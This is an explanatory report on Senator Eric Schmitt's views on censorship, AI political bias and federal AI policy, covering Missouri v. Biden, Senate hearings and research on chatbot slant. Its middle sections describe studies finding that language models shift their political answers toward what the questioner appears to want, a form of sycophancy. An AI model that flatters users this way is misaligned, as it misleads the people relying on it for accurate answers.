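# Senator Eric Schmitt on AI regulation, censorship and federal preemption of state laws

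## Who is Eric Schmitt, and how did a censorship lawsuit shape his view of technology policy?

Eric Schmitt, a Republican lawyer, has represented Missouri in the United States Senate since January 2023. He spent eight years in the state senate and two as state treasurer before Governor Mike Parson appointed him attorney general, an office he held from January 2019 until he joined the U.S. Senate. As attorney general, he brought 25 cases against the Biden administration in 20 months. He also sued the Chinese government over COVID-19 and filed several suits against Missouri school districts and counties that required masks. In the current 119th Congress, he sits on the Commerce, Armed Services and Judiciary committees and is vice chair of the Joint Economic Committee. His Commerce seat matters most for AI because that committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation.

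As a senator, Schmitt still talks about technology companies largely in the terms of *Missouri v. Biden*, one of the suits against the Biden administration. Readers need some legal vocabulary to follow that case and the later fights over AI.

Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws, the states could no longer enforce them.

Jawboning is government officials pressing private companies, without a formal order, to remove or restrict speech. It matters legally because the First Amendment generally restrains the government and not private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no constitutional complaint unless the government was somehow behind the deletion (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In Senate testimony that Lima-Strong published in *Transcript* (2025), the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh said people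 use the word for both coercion and persuasion. Coercion, where an official threatens retaliation, is generally unconstitutional, but some persuasion has to be lawful.

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. As the National Constitution Center explains, a case must pass this test before a federal court can consider it.

### The lawsuit and the first two rulings

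Schmitt filed the case in 2022 with Jeff Landry, then Louisiana's attorney general. Five individuals joined the two states: the epidemiologists Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, who had co-written a well-known declaration against lockdowns; the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty; the Louisiana activist Jill Hines; and Jim Hoft, owner of the website The Gateway Pundit. Social media platforms had removed or demoted their posts on subjects such as vaccine side effects, election fraud and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a lab. The plaintiffs sued federal officials rather than the platforms, arguing that the officials had used threats and private pressure to get the posts taken down. The officials replied that they had only pointed out content that broke the platforms' own rules.

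*State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's opinion, gives the fullest public account of the evidence, and some of what officials said is hard to read as friendly advice. A White House official told one platform to take a post down "ASAP". Another accused Facebook of "hiding the ball", and a colleague wrote the next day that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In July 2021, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called online misinformation an urgent threat to public health, and President Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Within days, a White House official said the administration was reviewing the companies' legal liability. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House, then began removing material from a group of influencers it had earlier cleared of breaking its rules.

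The same record also contains milder evidence. One White House official wrote that platforms didn't need to remove posts expressing vaccine hesitancy, but that slowing their spread seemed reasonable. When the FBI flagged posts around elections, the platforms took them down only about half the time.

On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. His *Judgment* (2023) for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana restricted officials at the White House, the FBI, the State Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several other bodies. Its ten prohibitions covered far more than threats. Officials could not flag lawful posts to a company to encourage their removal, ask for reports on what it had taken down, or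 work with outside research groups such as the Stanford Internet Observatory to encourage removals. Doughty made exceptions for matters such as crime, national security threats and foreign interference in elections.

Doughty also wrote that the evidence "depicts an almost dystopian scenario" and compared the government's role to an Orwellian "Ministry of Truth". People often quote the "dystopian" line, usually without its opening, in which Doughty cautioned that the case was still young and that he was judging only the plaintiffs' likelihood of success. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, whose lawyers represented some of the plaintiffs, included that caution in its press release (NCLA, 2023). Schmitt, by then a senator, called the ruling "a huge win for the First Amendment and a blow to censorship" (Fortune, 2023).

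The Fifth Circuit agreed with the core of Doughty's reasoning but threw out most of his order. In its revised opinion of October 3, 2023, it described two ways a platform's decision can become the government's. Officials can coerce the company by saying things a reasonable person would take as a threat of punishment. Or they can "significantly encourage" it by becoming so involved that the company no longer decides independently. The court found that the FBI had probably done both. The CDC had made no threats and had no power over the platforms, but the judges thought it had significantly encouraged them, because companies had let it decide what counted as false. One platform wrote that it could remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them". The court also upheld Doughty's findings against the White House, the Surgeon General and CISA.

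It reversed him on the State Department and on the infectious disease institute that Anthony Fauci had led. Fauci's public statements, the judges held, were ordinary government speech. (Schmitt still mentions that he deposed Fauci when he describes what the lawsuit achieved. The appeals court saw nothing in Fauci's conduct to forbid.)

The judges struck down nine of the ten prohibitions, mainly because Doughty had banned "urging" and "encouraging", which officials may lawfully do. They worried that his wording might stop the Surgeon General from publicly asking companies to keep cigarette advertisements away from children. They kept the sixth prohibition but rewrote it to bar only coercion and significant encouragement.

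### Why the Supreme Court rejected the case

The Supreme Court put the order on hold while it considered the case, now named *Murthy v. Missouri*. On June 26, 2024, it reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. It held that neither the states nor the five individuals had standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

In *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, Howe explains Justice Amy Coney Barrett's reasoning for the majority. The plaintiffs wanted an order controlling what officials did next, so evidence of past censorship was not enough. They had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, a platform would restrict at least one of them because of a defendant's actions. Barrett thought they had not shown that the officials caused the earlier restrictions, since the platforms had moderated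 similar content long before the officials got involved. Hines had the best evidence of the plaintiffs, but Facebook had been acting against her pages before nearly all of its communications with the White House and the CDC. Barrett also thought the plaintiffs had not shown a substantial risk of future harm from the officials' actions. By August 2022, when Hines joined the suit, the officials' messages about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle", and the platforms kept enforcing their policies as the government wound down its pandemic response.

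Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have held that Hines had standing and that the White House coerced Facebook. He warned that the majority had let a successful pressure campaign stand as "an attractive model for future officials".

The Court decided that a plaintiff must connect particular officials to particular removals, and that a general atmosphere of pressure is not enough. It did not decide whether the Biden administration had coerced anyone. It also did not say where lawful pressure ends, which was the question the digital rights group EFF had most wanted answered. The principle against coercion was never in much doubt. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had considered claims that New York officials pressured insurers to cut ties with the gun lobby, and Volokh told the Senate that the justices found the allegation of coercion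 adequate. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line in such cases as one between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce".

### How the case ended

In August 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024) vacated Doughty's order. Doughty then let the plaintiffs seek more evidence on standing. The suit might have gone on for years, but the defendant, the federal government, more or less changed sides. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had censored Americans by pressuring social media companies. Two plaintiffs also left the case to work for agencies they had been suing. Bhattacharya left to run the National Institutes of Health, and Kulldorff took a post in the health department.

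On March 23, 2026, the parties signed a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. Doughty approved it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, and the Louisiana Attorney General announced that it ended the litigation. For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from dictating or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions.

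The *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrow. Its injunction covers only the plaintiffs' own content on five platforms. It leaves out the White House and the FBI, though White House emails had been the most striking evidence in the case. If an agency breaks the terms, the court can do little more than order it to withdraw the offending statement.

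Schmitt presented the settlement as a much larger victory. His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) carries the subtitle "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". But the parties agreed that, except where the text explicitly provides otherwise, nobody may treat the decree as an admission on any question of law or fact. The decree's introduction quotes Trump's executive order on censorship, but the quoted passage is the president's accusation against his predecessor, which no judge tested. Schmitt also told "every American who is tired of being silenced" that the victory was theirs, though the injunction doesn't protect Americans who were not plaintiffs.

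The lawsuit did succeed in bringing to light the emails that three justices and a unanimous appeals panel found alarming. But it produced no final judgment that the government broke the law, although Schmitt often speaks as if it had.

### The October 2025 hearing

On October 8, 2025, five months before the settlement, Schmitt presided over a Commerce Committee hearing on jawboning because the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was absent. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), opens with Schmitt quoting Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. In the passage, people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

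Schmitt said the West was heading down this path, and gave as examples British arrests over speech, the European Union's law on online platforms and the conduct he had sued over. He said Alito had called *Missouri v. Biden* one of the most important First Amendment cases "in American history". Howe reports that Alito said "in years", and suggested only that the case could be that important.

Schmitt then complained that the companies had been censoring well before Biden took office. He said they had all suppressed the story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and that Twitter had suspended conservatives. He meant this as a further charge against the industry, but it weakens the lawsuit's claim that Biden's officials caused the censorship. As Barrett pointed out, that is harder to show if the platforms were already censoring without them.

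He urged Congress to pass two of his own bills. The Censorship Accountability Act would let private citizens sue federal officials who censor their speech online. Volokh noted that Congress has allowed such suits against state governments for more than a century, and he favored allowing them against the federal government too. Another witness, the journalist Alex Berenson, testified that a judge had just dismissed his suit over a Twitter ban even though the government had conceded that it violated his rights. Because damages compensate for past harm, a plaintiff like Hines would presumably not have to prove that the censorship was about to happen again, though she would still have to prove that an official caused it.

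The COLLUDE Act would penalize the companies. A platform that censored speech at the government's behest would lose its protection under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. White House officials had talked of changing Section 230 while they were pressing the platforms, and the Fifth Circuit counted that among the signs of pressure. Schmitt would use the threat of losing the same protection to discourage platforms from complying. A statute is more open than a threat in an email, but a company caught between an angry official and the loss of its legal protection may not feel much freer. As his office describes it, the bill would not affect moderation that a company undertakes on its own, which was half of his complaint.

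Democrats spent much of the hearing on Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Carr had demanded that ABC act against the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks on the air, saying "We can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC temporarily suspended Kimmel's show. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that asking companies to enforce their own policies is different from threatening a business one regulates. Volokh, who was no ally of the Democrats at the hearing, agreed that Carr's remarks looked like attempted coercion. Cruz had also criticized Carr, but Schmitt did not mention him in his opening statement.

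Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Clash Over Big Tech 'Jawboning' and FCC Power* (2025) notes that two Democrats, Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, had themselves signed a letter in 2018 asking the FCC to investigate the broadcaster Sinclair for distorting the news. Cantwell claimed that the Supreme Court had rejected the censorship allegations because the platforms used their independent judgment. Schmitt correctly replied that the Court had ruled on standing, not on the merits. Her point about independent judgment does, however, reflect the majority's doubts about whether the government had caused the platforms' decisions.

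### From social media to AI

Schmitt applies the lawsuit's general argument to AI. He argues that officials can cite a danger as a reason to make companies suppress lawful speech. The reason cited in 2021 was public health, and in AI policy it is usually "safety".

At this hearing, however, Cruz, not Schmitt, made that connection. In a written statement that Schmitt entered into the record on his behalf, Cruz said that officials censor "under the guise of 'safety' or 'national security'". He accused the Biden administration of having "volun-told" AI developers to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech, and he said the effort was continuing through laws in California, Colorado and New York. Schmitt's own opening remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published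 in *Sen. Schmitt*, do not mention NIST, AI testing or state AI laws; the closest they come is the *Dune* quotation. His own case on AI appears elsewhere, beginning with his questioning of Google about its Gemini model.

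## What does Schmitt say is wrong with AI models, and what remedy does he want?

Schmitt says AI models give left-wing answers and present them as fact. He made this complaint at two Senate hearings in 2025, first to President Trump's science adviser and then to Google.

### Gemini's "woke backbone"

On October 29, 2025, three weeks after Schmitt presided over the jawboning hearing, the Commerce Committee questioned executives from Google and Meta. Schmitt first accused Google's search engine of bias against Trump. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, told him there was "no political manipulation of our search results". Schmitt then asked Erickson whether George Washington was Black. When Erickson said no, Schmitt asked why Google's Gemini had produced a picture of a Black George Washington.

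As Lima-Strong transcribed the exchange, Erickson called the picture a mistake by an early version of Gemini. He said Google had taken the product down, put teams to work on the problem and held back a new release until it was satisfied. Schmitt replied that Google had fixed the picture but not the cause, saying "you still have a woke backbone to Gemini". He cited "a Hoover Institute study" for this, then returned to search before Erickson could respond. His office's press release on the hearing, *Senator Schmitt Questions Witnesses about the Biden Administration’s Efforts to Censor Conservatives* (2025), covers search and censorship but does not mention Gemini.

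Schmitt didn't name the study's authors. The most likely candidate is a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, which houses the Hoover Institution. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how the researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a slant in the models of seven.

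That is good evidence for Schmitt's general complaint, but it is close to the opposite of what he told Google. If he had this study in mind, he was using it against the wrong company. People rated Google's models the least slanted of any company's, with an average score statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's perceived slant was four times as large as Google's. Westwood's lab, the Polarization Research Lab, also reported in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that Gemini came across as the most neutral.

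A later Washington Post test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), had similar results. Schaul put questions from the same study to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and sorted the answers by whether they made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only the left-leaning side in 7 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Google told the Post that Gemini "is designed to provide balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology". OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Anthropic objected that its model Claude usually has more room for context.

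Schmitt's word "backbone" suggests a political lean beneath Gemini's careful answers, and he may have a point, because a lean does appear when researchers make Gemini choose. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 fixed items. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the furthest left, at -1.23 on a scale from -2 to 2. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which a different Gemini model repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. Whether Gemini appears to lean left therefore depends heavily on how one asks, and the same problem affects the demonstration Schmitt gave seven weeks earlier.

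### Six questions for ChatGPT

On September 10, 2025, Schmitt questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. LLMs learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and Schmitt said they are "only as good as the data that they are trained on" (transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026).

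Schmitt's example of bad data was Wikipedia, which he called "a hellscape of left-wing propaganda". He said many popular models use it to help judge which news outlets to trust, and that Wikipedia puts CNN and MSNBC in the top rank. He gave no source for this account of how the models work.

Even if he is right about Wikipedia, source material probably explains only part of the lean. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to hold a conversation, partly by having people rank its answers. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared finished chatbots with "base" models that hadn't gone through this later stage. Rozado, who used another AI model to help judge the lean, found that both kinds mostly made left-leaning policy recommendations, but that the lean was generally milder in the base models. Some of the lean therefore seems to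 come from the companies' choices about what counts as a good answer, which might fit Schmitt's suspicions better than Wikipedia's influence does.

Schmitt then read out answers that his staff had obtained from ChatGPT within the past hour.

| What his staff asked | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Should children receive gender-affirming care? | Yes |
| Is gender-affirming care safe? (after a mention of its risks) | Yes |
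| Should the curriculum include LGBTQ books for children? | Yes |
| Are masks effective against the spread of COVID-19? | Yes |
| Is God real? | No |
| Was COVID made in a lab? | No |

He called this "content bias that is inherent". The answers are weak evidence of that, because four of the six prompts, as he read them, told ChatGPT to answer only yes or no. He went on to complain about models "definitively giving answers", but his staff's yes-or-no prompts had ruled out any other kind. He also overstated the "yes" on safety, describing it as a claim that gender-affirming care is "totally safe for kids", though that prompt hadn't mentioned children.

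The questions also differ in kind. Whether masks work is a matter of evidence, and the answer depends on the mask and how people wear it. The origin of COVID is also a factual question, but the answer is disputed. A virus can escape from a lab without having been made there, so ChatGPT's "no" is compatible with the lab leak theory. Gender-affirming care involves both medical evidence and values, the choice of school books is mostly about values, and an answer about God can't be tested for accuracy. Someone who gave ChatGPT's six answers would probably be on the left, which was Schmitt's point, but a careful person would refuse to answer most of these questions in one word.

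The yes-or-no format can also skew a model's answers. If a model has a settled view and answers "yes" to "do you approve?", it should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this in 1.35 million trials of ten leading models on moral dilemmas. Every configuration showed at least one bias unrelated to the merits of the case, such as a preference for the word "no" or for the last option. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English, rephrasing a neutral choice between A and B as a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31 and 203 percent, depending on the model.

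Huang's dilemmas weren't political, and nobody knows how large the effect would be on Schmitt's questions. But Schmitt's staff could have checked by reversing the wording and asking each question several times. Schmitt read out one answer to each question and mentioned no such checks.

Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat who spoke next, complained instead that ChatGPT had given her wrong information about herself. She said that for her the issue was whether a model was "smart or dumb".

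### What larger studies have found

Better-designed tests mostly support Schmitt on the direction of the bias. Törnberg and Schimmel also gave their six models 1,540 questions from Pew opinion surveys. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

The researchers then added a sentence identifying the person asking as a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. Identifying the person as a progressive Democrat moved the answers left by much less, perhaps because they had little room to move further. When the researchers gave no identity and asked the models what the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Törnberg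 and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is sycophancy, meaning that models tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

If that's right, a conservative who mentions their politics may get quite different answers from the ones Schmitt's staff got. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT agreed with everybody, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated only conservatives. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with others. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user.

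Models may also lean differently once they face a concrete decision. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found the usual lean to the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the government's summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and had them vote. Gemini refused almost every time. The other eight agreed most with parties of the center and center-right. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. These models also had to answer in one word, and Swiss referenda may be a poor guide to American arguments about gender or guns.

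Schmitt could fairly cite most of this research to support the claim that chatbots lean left when a stranger asks them about politics, but it gives less support for calling that lean "inherent".

### The executive order on "woke AI"

Kratsios told Schmitt that the White House shared his concern and offered an executive order as the answer. Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025, the day the administration released its AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. The order tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers follow two principles.

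One is truth-seeking, which requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and, in the White House's words, "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A one-word answer on the origin of COVID would fail that standard, though a prompt that demands one word leaves little room to express uncertainty.

The other principle is ideological neutrality. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes it as a rule that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. Schmitt had described a bias that models absorb from their sources, which would seem to fall outside this rule if no developer intended it.

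When Kratsios testified, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, was still working out what the principles meant in practice. In December, OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to start writing the principles into their LLM contracts and to set up a way for employees to report outputs that violate them. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies must also review existing contracts and modify them where needed.

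The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance mainly as a set of disclosure rules in its analysis, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Vendors face "minimum" and "enhanced" transparency requirements, and an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have begun to apply it. On May 8, 2026, nearly two months after OMB's deadline, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set mandatory procedures for the whole department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

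It is unclear whether the administration will apply the principles evenly. At the same September hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, pressed Kratsios about the government's use of Grok, which had produced antisemitic material. Kratsios would not directly commit to keeping such a system out of federal agencies, according to *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*, from Rosen's office.

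### Audits or competition?

Schmitt's preferred remedy is unclear. He asked Kratsios whether the government favored "disclosure requirements or audit standards or something", without proposing either. At the same time, he brought up a chatbot conversation that he said had led to a suicide, which is a different problem from political bias. After Kratsios described the order, Schmitt said that bias was a reason for "having as many players in the marketplace as possible". He hoped that a competitor would offer something more truthful and that people could "make their own decisions". He did not return to disclosure or audits.

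Disclosure and competition can work together, since people need a way to compare chatbots in order to choose a less biased one. Audit standards are harder to reconcile with the market Schmitt described, because someone has to define a neutral answer and every competitor then has to meet that definition. The auditor would also have to decide what kind of user to simulate, given how far Törnberg and Schimmel moved the results with one sentence. Audits can also go out of date quickly. Timoneda found that Grok stopped accommodating liberals on abortion between two releases while its average position stayed flat, so a test that tracked only the average would have missed the change.

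Competition has so far produced less variety than Schmitt hopes for, and new companies may simply add similar models. Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, yet in the Post's test it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. Schaul found that Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. Barmettler found that leading models agreed with one another on the Swiss questionnaire more than politicians from the same party did.

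Hall, the Stanford researcher, sees some appeal in models with openly different politics, because no single company would then be setting values for everyone. But he worries that people would choose models whose answers match what they already believe. His study also tested a much simpler approach, telling the models to be neutral, which a company or a federal agency can do with a line of instructions. People found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, Harrison reports.

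### Can the government judge neutrality?

The constitutional objection is that officials who decide which answers are neutral can reward the answers they like. In a letter to AI companies, Senator Ed Markey called the executive order "patently unconstitutional" and said the government should not use its purchasing power to push companies toward particular political views. Hall complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration, in its push against ideological bias, had not explained how to measure bias or how to avoid "sliding into government censorship". At the October hearing, Will Creeley of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, similarly said that social media sites should set their own rules, and he objected to government efforts to dictate them.

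The reply is that the government is acting as a customer. An agency has to choose some chatbot for its staff, and it may reasonably want one that doesn't argue politics with them. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep selling whatever it likes to everyone else.

This is a strong defense of the order as a purchasing rule, but Kratsios told Schmitt it was also a tool to "move the companies in a direction toward truth seeking and accurate models". He said the administration had "a lot of leverage" because nearly all the big developers want federal business, and he spoke of getting such models to the American people as well as to federal offices. A developer could build a separate version for the government, but if it finds one model cheaper to maintain, the government's terms will also shape what the public uses.

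Unlike jawboning, the order is public and puts its demands in written contracts, but it is still an attempt by officials to influence what private companies' products say about politics. Schmitt brought up his own censorship lawsuit in response to Kratsios, but he criticized the Biden administration and did not object to the order's leverage over companies.

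## What is his case against federal AI safety policy?

Schmitt made his clearest objection to the Biden administration's AI policy at the September 2025 hearing. After reading out ChatGPT's answers, he told Kratsios that the previous administration "was trying to lock in monopolies in exchange for this kind of stuff", apparently meaning censorship and slanted answers. Kratsios agreed and said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, that the aim had been to have "a small handful" of developers that the government could control by setting standards at NIST.

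Neither man gave an example, and their accounts differed slightly. Kratsios described officials who wanted control, while Schmitt described a trade in which companies would suppress speech in return for protection from competitors. A more ordinary complaint is that the cost of complying with regulation falls hardest on small companies. That can be true even if nobody in government wanted a monopoly or cared what chatbots said.

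### What the Biden order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI in October 2023. Its most demanding provision applied to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), more than any model at the time was thought to have used. These companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require a license or government approval to release a model.

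The reporting duty therefore fell mostly on the largest developers and spared nearly everyone else, which suggests that it wasn't meant to protect the largest developers. The order also told agencies to promote competition in AI and to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals.

The order's legal basis is easier to attack. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, but Congress had never voted for a reporting system for AI. Schmitt usually cares about this kind of issue. In 2024, after the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, he formed a working group on limiting agency power, according to his office's *Senator Schmitt Recaps Second Year in Senate* (2024). But he did not raise the order's legal basis with Kratsios.

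The AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up inside NIST, had even less power. MeriTalk lists its work as research, safety evaluations and guidelines, including some on detecting synthetic content. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. A competitor could release a model without such an agreement, although two leading companies working closely with a federal agency might look like Kratsios's "small handful".

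Kratsios also said the Biden administration had been "very hesitant" to encourage open source models, which anyone can download and build on. Hostility to such models would have helped the leading companies. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied open models under Biden's order, advised in July 2024 against restricting them at that time.

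The most direct evidence for the monopoly charge is a secondhand account from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He said in late 2024 that Biden officials had told him they expected a few large companies, working closely with the government, to control AI. Neither Schmitt nor Kratsios cited Andreessen, and nothing in the order would have carried out such a plan.

The argument about costs is stronger. A company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb a rule that would sink a startup, and a government that begins by asking for reports may later ask for more. Big companies may even welcome the rules. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. That fits Schmitt's suspicion, though the bill provided for voluntary guidelines, and a company might simply prefer to deal with one federal body.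 By May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release, as Lima-Strong reported. He would hardly have said so if he expected vetting to protect OpenAI. (He had been much friendlier to regulation two years earlier, so a cynic could reply that his views follow the party in power.)

Schmitt has followed his complaints about concentration with legislation. In December 2024, he and Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, and they have since reintroduced it. His office's *Senator Schmitt Renews Bipartisan Push to Support AI, Cloud Computing Innovation* notes that the Defense Department had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to a handful of companies. The bill would require a competitive award process when the department buys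 AI or cloud services from a company that earns at least $50 million a year from the department. The department would also have to keep exclusive rights to government data, lower barriers for small businesses and consider using several cloud providers.

This bill is the best evidence that Schmitt's worry about monopolies is sincere, since it has nothing to do with speech and he worked with a Democrat on it. It also shows that he will support extra rules for large AI companies when he thinks those rules help their competitors.

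### Misinformation and the NIST standards

The part of Schmitt's charge that concerns speech has some support in NIST's guidance. He raised it when Altman and three other technology executives testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. According to the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said he was concerned that AI might end up "policing" misinformation, and recalled that NIST's latest voluntary standards had listed its spread as a risk.

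He was right about the standards. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI lists twelve risks, including "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. The reporting duty in Biden's order instead concerned models that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling against the CDC suggests how a voluntary standard could lead to censorship, though the two are very different. If AI developers deferred to NIST on misinformation as the platforms had deferred to the CDC, Schmitt could make a similar argument about chatbots. He would need to show that developers had done so, and he has not pointed to an answer that any developer changed because of NIST.

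Altman agreed with Schmitt that jailing people for what they say online is un-American, and said adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. But he called it "a little bit dangerous" to discuss AI in the same way as social media, because people use chatbots one on one. When Facebook removes a post, it silences the person who wrote it and keeps everyone else from reading it, but nobody's post disappears when ChatGPT declines to repeat a claim. Schmitt could fairly answer that a slant repeated across hundreds of millions of private conversations is harder to notice than a deleted post. But he had run out of time, and said only that he would follow up.

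When Schmitt brought up monopolies in September, he was attacking a Biden policy that his own side had already largely dismantled or rewritten. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tested models under voluntary agreements. In July, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main AI risk framework. The administration was also still interested in using standards to influence speech. At the September hearing, Kratsios told Cruz that standards bodies could play a "very critical role" in promoting free speech abroad.

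### Earlier fights over AI and speech

Schmitt seems to have said little about the Biden order or the AI Safety Institute while they existed. His office's review of 2024 lists 14 bills and many letters and amendments, but mentions neither. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on the institute by voice vote on July 31, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so there is no record of how he voted. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* reports that it was Cruz who tried to remove the institute from the bill.

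In 2024, Schmitt attacked spending and rules that he thought would lead to censorship or "woke AI". In February, he accused the Biden administration of being "addicted to censoring Americans' speech" after reports that the National Science Foundation was paying for AI tools to fight misinformation (NewsBusters' *Sen. Eric Schmitt Skewers Biden Admin* (2024)). He also wrote to the foundation's director to ask for a full list of the program's projects, according to The Daily Wire's *Senate GOP Probe National Science Foundation*. Of his complaints, this one is closest to his lawsuit, because the government was funding tools that might help someone else remove speech.

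In March 2024, Schmitt introduced an amendment to stop the NTIA from spending $337 million of broadband money on administration. His office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces Amendment to Limit the NTIA’s Ability* (2024) said the money would fund an "Orwellian 'algorithmic justice' bureaucracy". The press release's only evidence of such a bureaucracy is one "Algorithmic Justice position" that the agency had recently created, and Schmitt himself spoke of "potential woke AI". His better argument was that the agency had justified at most two-thirds of the money. The Senate rejected the amendment 59 to 37 (Bill Sponsor, 2024).

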